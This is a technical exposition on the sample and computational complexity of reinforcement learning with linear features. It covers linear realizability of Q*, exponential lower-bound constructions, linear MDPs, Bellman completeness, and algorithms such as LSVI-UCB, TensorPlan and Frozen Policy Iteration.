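A span of features contains infinitely many functions, so bounds that count candidates do not apply to it, but d numbers per period are enough to single out any member. Suppose Q* belongs to the span. For each period t there is then an unknown vector of weights $\theta_t$ such that

$$Q^\star_t(x,a)=\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\theta_t$$

for every state and action, where $\phi_t(x,a)$ is the list of d feature values, which the learner can compute. Nothing else restricts the environment. Rewards and transition probabilities need not be linear in the features, and neither do the Q-functions of other policies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, describe this as arguably the weakest assumption under which a linear fit makes sense.

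### Linear independence and the dH bound

In a deterministic system, assuming that only Q* is linear is enough for efficient exploration. Suppose the learner knows Q* at state-action pairs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ in period t, and the feature vector of a new pair z is a weighted sum of theirs, $\phi_t(z)=\sum_i c_i\phi_t(z_i)$. Taking the inner product with $\theta_t$ gives $Q^\star_t(z)=\sum_i c_iQ^\star_t(z_i)$, so the learner can compute the value at z without visiting it. If the new feature vector is not such a sum, some vector w is orthogonal to all the earlier feature vectors but not to the new one. Adding w to $\theta_t$ changes the value at z without changing the known values, so the known values do not determine $Q^\star_t(z)$.

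Dependence as the eluder dimension defines it is therefore ordinary linear dependence within a period. At most d vectors with d coordinates can be linearly independent, and each period has its own weights, so the eluder dimension is at most dH. OCP therefore acts suboptimally in at most dH episodes. With 20 features and 20 periods, that is 400 episodes, regardless of the number of states. The number of actions affects only the computing time. If all periods share a single weight vector, the bound falls to d.

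Wen and Van Roy point out that the same bound follows from earlier work on "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner must either predict a value exactly or decline to predict. For a noiseless linear function of d features, the learner has to decline at most d times.

### The chain with random features

For their test on the 50-state chain, Wen and Van Roy made Q* itself the first feature in each period and the constant 1 the second. They filled in the remaining features with independent draws from a normal distribution. This puts Q* in the span by design, but OCP does not know which feature matters. They varied the number of features from 2 to 20, ran 1,500 episodes each time, and averaged over 100 repetitions with fresh random features. (With two features nothing is random, so they needed only one run.)

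The earlier result of about 900 episodes, compared with a bound of 1,000, is for 20 features. Total regret grew linearly with the number of features, in line with the bound.

The early periods account for most of the difference between 900 and 1,000. In period t the learner can have reached only t + 1 states, which gives 2(t + 1) state-action pairs, fewer than 20 in each of the first nine periods. Counting only the independent feature vectors the learner can reach lowers the bound to 910.

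On the same chain, OCP with a full table and no limit on the values goes 2,499 episodes without reward. Using twenty features, eighteen of them useless, reduces that number by almost two thirds. With only the two useful features, the bound is 100 episodes.

### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors

Random rewards in a single period are enough to destroy any guarantee of this kind. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, consider a planner that knows all the features in advance and has random access to a simulator. They prove that in the worst case it needs on the order of

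$$\min\{e^{cd},\,2^H\}$$

queries to act near-optimally, for some constant c > 0. The bound therefore covers online learners too. The transitions in their example are deterministic.

The proof relies on a fact about high-dimensional space. Only d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number grows exponentially if small inner products are allowed. To see why, pick k vectors at random by tossing a coin for each coordinate and setting it to $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Every vector has length 1. The inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs, so it is usually about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and it exceeds γ with probability at most $2e^{-\gamma^2d/2}$. Since there are fewer than k²/2 pairs, some choice keeps every inner product within γ as long as

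$$k\le e^{\gamma^2d/4}.$$

Weisz and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma with the constant 8 instead of 4. Even with the larger constant, a 2,000-dimensional space can contain six million unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most ¼ in absolute value, so the angle between any two is between 75 and 105 degrees.

Such vectors do not by themselves make learning hard. Suppose a problem has one period, each action a has its own vector $v_a$ as features, and the weights are the vector of one hidden action. The hidden action is worth 1 and every other action is worth between −γ and γ. A learner can sample a well-chosen set of roughly d actions, average out the noise and solve for the weights. This takes a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε, regardless of the number of actions. The small values of the wrong actions help identify the hidden action, so a hard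 example has to make them too small to measure.

### A hidden action in a tree

Weisz and colleagues do this by spreading the problem over H periods. One of k actions is the hidden one, and it is the same in every state. An episode follows these rules:

- The hidden action pays a fixed reward and ends the game.
- An action the learner has already taken in the same episode ends the game without a reward.
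- Any other action pays nothing and leads one level deeper into a tree.
- In the last period, an action of this third kind instead pays 1 with probability at most p and otherwise 0.

The probability p is tiny:

$$p=\frac13\Big(\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{H},$$

which is ⅓ · (⅔)^H for γ = ¼. In the first period, the hidden action is worth at least ¼ more than any other. Its advantage shrinks geometrically with each period the learner waits, until it is of order p at the bottom of the tree.

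The hard part is keeping Q* exactly linear. A wrong action gives no immediate reward, so its value must equal that of taking the hidden action one period later. Weisz and colleagues rescale the vectors at each node of the tree so that this equation holds whichever action is hidden. The features are therefore the same in all k versions of the environment and do not reveal the hidden action. They also include a constant, because without it the equation would force the features after some wrong actions to reveal the hidden vector's direction.

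A planner can identify the hidden action only by taking it or by observing the rare rewards in the last period. Weisz and colleagues compare this environment with a blank one in which every reward is zero. In the blank environment, there is some action that a planner making at most k/4 queries leaves untried with probability at least ¾. If that action is the hidden one, n queries that avoid it return the same results as in the blank environment with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. The planner therefore needs at least on the order of k or 1/p queries, whichever is smaller.

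With γ = ¼, 3,001 features and 50 periods, there are about 15 billion actions and p is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof then implies that any planner that guarantees a result within 0.07 of optimal needs at least 150 million queries on average. An episode contains at most 50 queries, so an online learner needs at least three million episodes.

Replacing each random payment in the last period with its average makes the environment deterministic but leaves Q* unchanged. One weight vector then works for all periods, and OCP acts suboptimally in at most 3,001 episodes. This guarantee requires OCP to read rewards of around 10⁻¹⁰ exactly, so it depends on perfect precision as well as on the absence of randomness.

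### How noise spoils the linear structure

In a deterministic system, an observed return can determine a value exactly, and linear extrapolation from exact values is exact. With noise, the learner can only estimate a value by averaging $n$ returns, which leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt n$. Extrapolating to other states and actions enlarges this error, which then enters the targets for the preceding period.

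Weisz and colleagues work out how fast it grows for least-squares value iteration, which fits the last period first and works backward. Their version samples a near-optimal set of state-action pairs in each period, chosen so that extrapolation does as little damage as possible. Even so, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $2+\sqrt{2d}$ per period. With 50 features the factor is 12, and over ten periods it compounds to about 6 × 10¹⁰. The method does find a policy within ε of optimal, but only after about

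$$\frac{H^5(2d)^{H+1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

queries, up to logarithms. The lower bound rules out any method that avoids exponential growth in both d and H.

The maximum over actions in the Bellman equation creates a further difficulty, because a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear. Suppose two actions have the same single feature, equal to 1, so every function in the class gives them the same value. The first action leads to a state whose two actions have features 1 and −1, and the second leads to a state where both actions have feature 1. If the true weight in the next period is 1, both states are worth 1 and Q* is linear. But a learner that considers the wrong weight −1 computes backups of 1 and −1, and every function in the class is off by at least 1 on one of them. OCP never fits a backup, but its guarantee fails when transitions are random and the value of an action becomes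 an average of such maxima.

### A constant action gap

The hidden action in the tree has an exponentially small advantage near the end. A natural way to exclude this is to assume a constant action gap, meaning that in every state the value of the best action exceeds that of every worse action by at least a fixed amount.

Du and colleagues showed that a gap does make the problem tractable when the learner has random access to a simulator. The learner starts with the last period and estimates Q* at every state to within less than half the gap, which is accurate enough to identify a best action everywhere. It then follows those actions to get unbiased samples of the values one period earlier, so errors no longer build up. The number of samples is polynomial in d, H and the inverse of the gap.

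Online learning stays exponentially hard, as Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*. Their environment again has a hidden action and nearly orthogonal vectors, this time with γ = ⅙, but here the transitions are random. Each of about $e^{d/288}$ actions has a state of its own, and an episode starts in one of these states at random. Taking the hidden action in any other state pays between ⅙ and ½ and ends the game. A wrong action a′ in state a pays a small negative amount and leads to the state of a′ with probability

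$$v_a\cdot v_{a'}+\tfrac13,$$

which lies between ⅙ and ½. Otherwise the game ends. (Taking a state's own action pays ⅛ and also ends it.) The action gap is 1/24 everywhere.

Before the last period, the rewards and transition probabilities for wrong actions depend only on the features, which are the same whichever action is hidden. The last-period rewards are large and do contain information about the hidden action, but with 50 periods the learner's chance of reaching them is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per episode. Wang and colleagues conclude that coming within 0.05 of optimal with probability above 0.1 requires a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. In the tree, by contrast, the informative rewards are easy to reach but too small to detect.

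With random access, the learner can go straight to the last period and read them. In the tabular case, random access does not change the order of the number of samples needed.

A guarantee that some policy reaches every state does not help an online learner either. Wang and colleagues modify the environment so that the hidden action leads to a special state from which all others are reachable, but the learner still has to find the hidden action first.

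They identify two conditions that, together with a gap, make online learning possible with a polynomial number of samples. The first prevents any policy's losses from being concentrated in rare states by requiring that, at every period, the average squared loss be at most a constant times the square of the average loss. The second, hypercontractivity, places a similar limit on the features each policy encounters, and it holds, for example, if those features follow a Gaussian distribution. For some policies in the hard environment, both constants are exponentially large. The number of samples the algorithm needs does not depend on the number of actions.

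### Returning to states already seen

Li and colleagues show that a form of local access, much weaker than random access, is enough. After playing an episode to the end, their learner may continue from any state it visited in that episode. With a constant action gap, the total number of samples, including those from reruns, is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and the inverse of the gap. Their algorithm adds optimistic bonuses to a least-squares fit and uses the known gap to decide when to return to an earlier state.

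In Wang and colleagues' environment, a wrong action still moves the learner to the next period with probability at least ⅙. A learner that reloads after each failure therefore needs, on average, at most six attempts per period and fewer than 300 transitions to reach the last period. Without reloading, its probability of getting there in an episode is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Once there, it can keep reloading to try about d different actions, then solve for the hidden vector.

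### When there are few actions

Both hard environments need a number of actions exponential in $d$, and Weisz and colleagues left open whether the problem remains hard with a small action set. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) partly answers this question. If the number of actions is at least about $\min\{d^{1/4},H^{1/2}\}$, the number of queries can still be exponential in that same quantity, even with random access and deterministic transitions. For 10,000 features and 100 periods, the threshold is ten actions, ignoring constants.

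The lower bound also implies that splitting actions into binary choices doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. A choice among 1,024 actions can be split into ten yes-or-no choices, one for each binary digit, which leaves only two actions per period. But the intermediate steps need their own features that keep Q* linear, and no general method can construct them efficiently from the original features.

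For a fixed number of actions, there is a positive result under a related assumption. The optimal state value $V^\star_t(x)=\max_aQ^\star_t(x,a)$ is the expected reward from state x onward under optimal play. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, assume that V*, rather than Q*, is a weighted sum of d known features, where each feature now depends on the state alone. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, finds a policy within ε of optimal with a number of queries polynomial in

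$$\Big(\frac{dH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{A}$$

and in a known bound on the size of the weights. It needs only local access.

TensorPlan keeps a set of candidate weight vectors and picks the one that predicts the highest value at the start. It then tests whether the candidate is consistent. At any state x, a correct candidate θ must satisfy the Bellman equation for at least one action. The product of the discrepancies over all actions is therefore zero:

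$$\prod_{a}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t(x,a)]+\mathbb{E}[\phi_{t+1}(x')]\cdot\theta-\phi_t(x)\cdot\theta\Big)=0.$$

With two actions, this is a quadratic equation in the weights. It becomes linear if the learner treats every product of two weights as a separate unknown. With A actions there are about $d^A$ such unknowns, so, ignoring sampling noise, at most about $d^A$ candidates can fail a test before the constraints determine the unknowns. For 20 features, this limit is about 400 with two actions and 10¹³ with ten.

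The product handles the maximum because it only has to express that some action satisfies the equation. Random next states are not a problem because V* is linear, so its average depends only on the average features. With a linear Q*, the next state's value is a maximum over actions, and random transitions put that maximum inside the average. If transitions are deterministic, there is only one next state, and a similar product over its actions works. Weisz, Szepesvári and György extend TensorPlan to linear Q* in this case, allowing noisy rewards. They leave open whether a fixed number of actions is enough when transitions are also random.

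When Q* is linear, the known results depend on the environment and on the learner's access to it, as follows. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and, if there is an action gap, its inverse.

| Environment | Online | Return to seen states | Query any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, any number of actions | At most dH suboptimal episodes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic transitions, noisy rewards, fixed number of actions | Polynomial from a fixed starting state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
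| Deterministic transitions, noisy rewards, many actions | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Random transitions, constant action gap, many actions | Exponential | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The online entry in the second row holds because replaying actions from a fixed starting state can stand in for local access.

Assuming that both V* and Q* are linear helps only if the assumption covers every state. Du and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of samples is then enough for any number of actions, provided the learner knows all the features in advance. If linearity holds only at states the learner can reach, the exponential lower bound of Weisz and colleagues applies again. A learner that knew which states were reachable could delete the rest and use the polynomial method, so identifying the reachable states must itself be exponentially hard. Assuming linearity only at reachable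 states is more realistic. In robotics, for instance, the reachable positions can form a complicated shape, and features that are correct everywhere would have to encode it.

### Computing time

A polynomial number of samples does not imply a polynomial amount of computation. TensorPlan must search for the most optimistic candidate that satisfies a set of polynomial equations, and Weisz and colleagues leave open how much computation this search requires. For the case where Q* and V* are both linear, Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, cite an earlier quasi-polynomial lower bound on computing time and a later exponential one.

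They prove their own results under a stronger assumption, that the Q-function of every policy in a given set is linear. If the set consists of policies that act greedily on some weighted sum of features, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in the set is NP-hard, even with two actions and random access to a simulator. For softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with such a sum, the computing time is exponential in roughly $d^{1/3}$, unless randomized algorithms can solve a standard logic problem (3-SAT) faster than most complexity theorists expect.

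## Linear features under stronger assumptions

When there is noise, an online learner can need exponentially many episodes even if Q* is linear, as in the hidden-action environments of the previous section. Theorists have therefore assumed more linearity, either in the environment's transitions and rewards, in the Bellman backup, or in the Q-function of every policy. Each of these assumptions reduces the number of episodes to a polynomial in d and H. For the last two, it is partly unresolved whether the computing time is also polynomial.

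### Three conditions and how they differ

In a linear MDP, average rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the known features. For each period t there are an unknown weight vector $w_t$ and an unknown vector-valued function $\mu_t$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t(x,a)]=\phi_t(x,a)\cdot w_t,\qquad P_t(x'\mid x,a)=\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\mu_t(x').$$

For example, there could be d fixed distributions over next states, with the features giving the proportions in which each state-action pair mixes them. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that $\mu_t$ can contain infinitely many unknown numbers, so no learner could estimate all the transition probabilities. It doesn't need to, because for any function V of the next state,

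$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')]=\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\sum_{x'}V(x')\,\mu_t(x'),$$

and this depends on only d unknown numbers.

Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker assumption. It requires rewards to be linear in the features, but the backup of a next-period function must be linear only when that function is itself a weighted sum of features.

The third condition is that the Q-function of every policy, including bad ones, is linear in the features. A policy's Q-function is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes a given action and then follows that policy.

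A linear MDP satisfies both of the other conditions, because the equation above holds for every V. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) proves that neither of these conditions implies the other, and that neither implies a linear MDP.

A two-period example shows why. The starting state has two actions, one leading to state y and the other to state z. Both actions have no reward and the single feature 1, so every function in the class gives them the same value.

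| Set-up | Linear MDP | Complete | Every policy linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each first action leads to y or z with equal probability; later rewards are linear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One action leads to y, the other to z. Both states offer the same two actions, with features 1 and 0 and rewards 1 and 0 | No | Yes | No |
| One action leads to y, the other to z. Each state offers a single unrewarded action with a feature of its own | No | No | Yes |
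| One action leads to y, the other to z. Each state offers two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and all four have features of their own | No | No | No |

Only the first set-up is a linear MDP, since two actions with the same features must have the same transition probabilities.

The second is complete because, for any weight θ, the best action has the same value, max(θ, 0), in both states. But if a policy takes the rewarded action in y and the unrewarded one in z, the first-period actions have values 1 and 0, and no function in the class assigns them those values.

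In the third, every policy earns zero reward, so all Q-functions are zero and therefore linear. A candidate with weight 1 on y's feature and 0 on z's has backups of 1 and 0 for the two first-period actions, so the class isn't complete. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses an example with this structure.

The fourth has a linear Q* because both first actions are worth 1 under optimal play, but it fails all three conditions. Without noise, OCP would work on any of the four.

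Completeness thus restricts the backups of functions that may not be the value of any policy, and the third condition restricts policies that no sensible learner would follow. The conditions are still closely related. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that an environment in which every policy's Q-function is linear becomes a linear MDP after a small modification that skips some states. In the third set-up, for instance, the first choice makes no difference, and always taking the action that leads to y leaves a linear MDP.

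### Why an extra feature can do harm

Adding a feature can break completeness, even when the feature is accurate. If the later actions in the second set-up get one more feature, equal to 1 in y and 0 in z, Q* is unchanged and still in the class. But a candidate that puts weight 1 on the new feature and 0 on the old one has backups of 1 and 0, which the first-period class can't represent.

A designer could fix this by adding a feature that distinguishes the two first-period actions. With more periods, that fix may require another in the period before it.

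If every policy's Q-function is linear in the features, it stays linear when a feature is added, because the old weights still work if the new feature gets weight zero. A linear MDP stays linear for the same reason. Ke and colleagues, who credit Chen and Jiang with observing that an added feature can break completeness, consider this a serious drawback in practice, where the features may come from a neural network with billions of parameters and nobody can check which ones to leave out.

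### LSVI-UCB, step by step

For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues gave the first algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes and polynomial computing time, without a simulator or further assumptions. It is least-squares value iteration with an optimistic bonus, or LSVI-UCB. Before each episode, it works backward from the last period:

1. For every past episode, it computes a target for period t, which is the reward received plus the highest current estimate at the state that came next.
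2. It fits weights $\hat w_t$ to these targets by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The penalty gives a unique answer even when the data don't cover every direction.
3. It adds a bonus and caps the result at H:

$$\hat Q_t(x,a)=\min\Big\{\phi_t(x,a)\cdot\hat w_t+\beta\sqrt{\phi_t(x,a)^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi_t(x,a)},\;H\Big\}.$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all past visits in period $t$. Once the algorithm has estimates for every period, it takes the action with the highest estimate throughout the episode.

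The square root, or width, measures how poorly the data cover a feature vector. With a table, it is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after n visits, so the bonus shrinks with visits in the usual way. With general features, experience with one action can also reduce the width for others. Suppose there are two features and the learner has made 99 visits, all to pairs with features (1, 0). The width is then 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). For (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.80, because most of that vector lies in the unexplored direction.

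The regret bound follows from adding up the bonuses, since an optimistic learner can't lose more than its estimates exceed the truth. In any one period, the squared widths of the pairs visited over N episodes sum to at most about d, up to logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the widths themselves sum to at most about √(dN). The proof needs β to be about dH, so over H periods the total is

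$$H\cdot dH\cdot\sqrt{dN}=\sqrt{d^3H^4N}.$$

The bound does not contain S or A. With 20 features and 20 periods, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below the trivial bound of HN after about 3.2 million episodes.

### The extra factor of √d

LSVI-UCB needs β to grow like d, rather than the √d that is enough in a linear bandit, because its regression targets depend on the data in a more complicated way.

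The regression targets include an estimate of the next state's value, which the algorithm computed from past episodes, including the ones it is now fitting. The estimate may therefore be too high at exactly the next states the learner saw. A standard concentration inequality applies only to a function fixed in advance. Jin and colleagues instead prove that the regression is accurate for every value function the algorithm could produce, so their error bound grows with the logarithm of the covering number of this set of functions.

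That number is large because the bonus involves a d × d matrix, while the weights have only d entries. Its logarithm is therefore of order d² instead of d, and β includes the square root of that logarithm, which adds the extra factor of √d.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed it with the algorithm LSVI-UCB++ in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. They split the estimated value of the next state into the true optimal value V* and the remaining error. The ordinary inequality applies to V* because V* doesn't depend on the data. The error still needs the argument that loosens the bound, since it depends on the data, but it shrinks as the learner improves and eventually contributes little.

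The algorithm also weights each observation by the inverse of its estimated variance, which saves a factor of √H by the same variance argument as in the tabular case. These variance estimates have to stay valid in later episodes, so the algorithm never lets an optimistic value estimate rise. Each estimate is therefore the minimum of all the earlier ones, and updating after every episode would make the class of possible value functions far too large. To limit its size, the algorithm updates only when the determinant of some $\Lambda_t$ has doubled, which happens at most about dH log N times. Updating rarely also reduces the computing time from order N² to order N.

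The resulting regret is

$$d\sqrt{H^3N}+d^7H^8$$

up to logarithms. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, had proved a lower bound of the same order as the first term for environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known models, and He and colleagues cite it as the lower bound for linear MDPs too. An earlier claim to have matched it, by Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, rested on a faulty proof. Their erratum credits He and colleagues, and independently Agarwal and colleagues, with the first valid results.

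With d = H = 20, the second term is about 3 × 10¹⁹, so LSVI-UCB has the smaller bound until about 10³⁰ episodes, far more than any realistic number. Tabular learning had a similar burn-in, which later work removed.

### Regret when there is an action gap

With an action gap of Δ, regret can grow logarithmically in N, and a rough calculation suggests its size. A learner with regret C√N loses C/√N per episode on average. This average falls below Δ after C²/Δ² episodes, when the total loss is C²/Δ, and mistakes should be rare from then on. For LSVI-UCB++, C is $dH^{3/2}$, so the total regret should be about d²H³/Δ.

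Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that the expected regret of a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++ is indeed at most

$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta}+d^6H^5$$

up to logarithms. Their proof finds the first period in each suboptimal episode in which the learner takes a worse action than it could, and counts losses and variances only from there. The best earlier bound for linear MDPs, for the original LSVI-UCB, was d³H⁵/Δ. The new bound is smaller only when 1/Δ exceeds about d³, so with 20 features the gap has to be below about 1/8,000. For a gap of 0.1, the older guarantee is still the better one.

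They also prove two lower bounds. Any algorithm whose bonus keeps the elliptical form above and stays active throughout learning can have regret of order d²H³/Δ, so a sharper analysis of LSVI-UCB++ can't improve the leading term by more than logarithmic factors. For all algorithms, the lower bound is dH³ log N/Δ. The proof uses pairs of environments where an action is optimal in the first and suboptimal in the second. A learner loses reward in the second if it tries the action often enough to tell them apart, and in the first if it doesn't. The two lower bounds differ by a factor of d, and a method that explores differently might be able to avoid this extra factor.

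### Why bonuses fail under completeness

LSVI-UCB adds a bonus to its estimates and then backs them up. The bonus isn't linear in the features, but in a linear MDP every function has a linear backup. Completeness guarantees this only for linear functions, so it doesn't cover estimates that include the bonus.

Suppose again that two first-period actions share the single feature 1, and that all rewards are zero. The first action leads to a state y with four actions, whose features are (½, ½), (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (−½, −½). The second leads with equal probability to a state whose actions have features (1, 0) and (−1, 0) or to one whose actions have features (0, 1) and (0, −1). For any weights θ₁ and θ₂, the best action in y has value (|θ₁| + |θ₂|)/2. The best values in the other two states are |θ₁| and |θ₂|, which average to the same number, so the class is complete.

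Suppose the learner has explored both directions equally well. Its bonus is then proportional to the length of the feature vector, which is 0.71 for every action in y and 1 for every action in the other two states. The optimistic values of the first-period actions should therefore be in the ratio 0.71 to 1. But these actions have the same feature, so any linear fit is wrong for at least one of them. Zanette and colleagues warn that such errors can grow exponentially as the algorithm works backward.

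Their own algorithm, ELEANOR, is optimistic without a bonus. It searches over the weight vectors of all H periods at once for the combination that predicts the highest value at the starting state:

$$\max_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}}\;\max_a\,\phi_0(x_0,a)\cdot\theta_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\theta_t-\hat\theta_t)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta_t-\hat\theta_t)\le\alpha\ \text{ for every } t,$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the ridge regression fit to targets computed with $\theta_{t+1}$. All the functions involved stay linear, so completeness applies at every step. The estimates may be too low in some later states, since raising a linear function in one place can lower it in another. But the identity from the introduction needs optimism only at the start of the episode.

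Keeping the functions linear also saves samples. Without a matrix in the value function, the logarithm of the number of possible functions is of order d, and the confidence width is about √d, as in a bandit. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 per period, the regret is of order dH²√N, a factor of √d smaller than that of LSVI-UCB, which needs a stronger assumption. LSVI-UCB++ later reduced the regret in linear MDPs by a further factor of √H. Zanette and colleagues show that this further reduction is impossible in their more general setting, where a single period may contain a linear bandit whose noise is as large as the reward of a whole episode.

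The disadvantage is that nobody has found an efficient way to do the search. The problem is not convex, because each fit depends on the next period's weights through a maximum over actions. In the example with d = H = 20, trying just ten values for each of the 400 weights would mean testing 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. GOLF and OLIVE have the same difficulty.

### Making completeness computable

An early way to avoid the search was to assume that exploration is easy. *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (2020) gives a computationally tractable algorithm for complete classes if the learner can reach every direction in feature space under some policy.

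Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, returned to bonuses and designed one that does have a linear backup. They draw a random weight vector w from a normal distribution with covariance $\Lambda_t^{-1}$, so that w tends to be large in poorly explored directions, and average the best value it gives:

$$F_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_a\,w\cdot\phi_t(x,a)\Big].$$

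For each fixed w, completeness makes the backup of the maximum linear, and an average of linear functions is linear. In the example above, this bonus is 0.80 in all three later states, so the two first-period actions no longer conflict.

A second problem remains. The regression targets in each period include the bonuses of all later periods, so larger bonuses later on mean larger errors now, and the current bonus has to be larger still to cover them. Over H periods, it can grow to $d^{O(H)}$. LSVI-UCB prevents this by capping its estimates at H, but a cap usually destroys the linear backup. Golowich and Moitra construct a capped bonus that keeps it, at the cost of a factor that is exponential in the number of actions. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are

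$$\Big(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(A)}.$$

This is polynomial for any fixed A. If we ignore the constant in the exponent and set d = H = 20 and ε = 1, the expression is 640,000 with two actions and about 10³⁶ with ten. Golowich and Moitra know of no other problem in reinforcement learning where a natural algorithm for two actions fails to extend to many.

If transitions are deterministic, the number of actions can be large, even when rewards and starting states are random. The method of Wu and colleagues, which adds noise only in directions the data have not covered, applies in this setting. But it relies on a subroutine that maximizes a linear function over all states and actions, which can be intractable when there are many states.

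The algorithm in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) needs only a way to find the best action in a given state. If there are finitely many actions, the learner can check each one. The algorithm goes through the periods in order and collects a small set of policies whose average feature vectors form a barycentric spanner, a set of d vectors whose linear combinations, with coefficients of bounded size, give all the other reachable vectors. The bound matters because large coefficients magnify noise. For example, a learner with data on (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) has to predict the value at (0, 1) by subtracting 100 times the first value from 100 times the second.

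Once it has the spanner, the algorithm estimates the reward weights of each period, then plans as if rewards were deterministic. This order lets Mhammedi and colleagues avoid assuming a bound on the weights of a Q-function, which can grow without limit from period to period even when the reward weights are small. Several earlier methods, including that of Golowich and Moitra, had to assume such a bound. The algorithm's sample complexity and running time are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε.

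### When every policy has a linear Q-function

Under the third condition, a learner can evaluate a policy by regression on the total rewards it observes. The learner doesn't need to back up estimated values, so completeness doesn't matter. The regression requires data from the policy being evaluated.

With local access, this is easy to arrange. Yin and colleagues, among others, have the planner return to a saved state and run the current policy from there as often as necessary. An online learner can't return to a saved state. According to Ke and colleagues, Weisz and colleagues gave the first online algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples, in 2023. It searches a large and complicated set of plausible functions for the most optimistic one, and a polynomial-time method was left as an open problem. In 2025, Mhammedi replaced the search with calls to a subroutine for cost-sensitive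 classification, but that classification problem can be NP-hard in the worst case.

Ke and colleagues' algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, runs in polynomial time online if transitions are deterministic. Rewards may be noisy, and starting states may be random or even chosen by an adversary. For each period, the algorithm keeps a list of state-action pairs, each with the total reward that followed. A pair counts as covered if its width, computed from the list, is at most some threshold η. An episode then goes as follows:

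1. In a state with an uncovered action, the learner takes such an action. In any other state, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. After the episode, it looks for the last period in which it took an uncovered action. It adds only that pair to the list, with the rewards from that period onward, and discards the rest of the episode.
3. When all the actions in a state have become covered, it freezes the state. From then on, its estimates there use only the data it had at that moment, so its choice in that state never changes.

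Freezing the learner's choices keeps old data valid. After the last uncovered action, the learner passed only through states in which every action was covered, and its choices in those states no longer change. Because transitions are deterministic, the current policy would follow the same path from that point. The recorded total is therefore still a fair sample for the current policy, however much that policy has changed in other states.

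The sample complexity comes from counting additions to the lists. Each list can hold at most about d/η² pairs, up to logarithms, because every new pair has a width above η. Once every action in the starting state is covered, the episode loses at most about $H\sqrt{dH}\,\eta$. For a loss of ε, the threshold has to satisfy η² ≈ ε²/(dH³). With H lists, the number of episodes that fall short by more than ε is then at most about

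$$H\cdot\frac{d}{\eta^2}=\frac{d^2H^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With d = H = 20 and ε = 1, that is 64 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

A second version of the algorithm runs at several accuracy levels together and bounds the number of bad episodes by d²H⁶/ε² for every ε. By the conversion in the introduction, this gives regret of order

$$dH^3\sqrt N.$$

For H = 1, the regret is d√N, which is optimal for linear bandits. The bound has a high power of H because the method must keep good actions available at all accuracy levels. The method extends beyond linear features to any class of bounded eluder dimension that contains the Q-function of every policy, and $\dim_E$ and a log covering number then replace d² in the bound.

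The hidden-action tree of the previous section also has deterministic transitions and noisy rewards, so it must contain policies whose Q-functions aren't linear.

Ke and colleagues tested the simpler version on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping an inverted pendulum upright. They divided each state variable into four tiles to get features and, for the pendulum, limited the learner to four actions and 60 steps. To save memory, they kept only the last 20 covariance matrices for each period, unlike in the version they analysed. Over five runs, the algorithm did better on average with freezing than without it. This result supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how the algorithm compares with methods used in practice.

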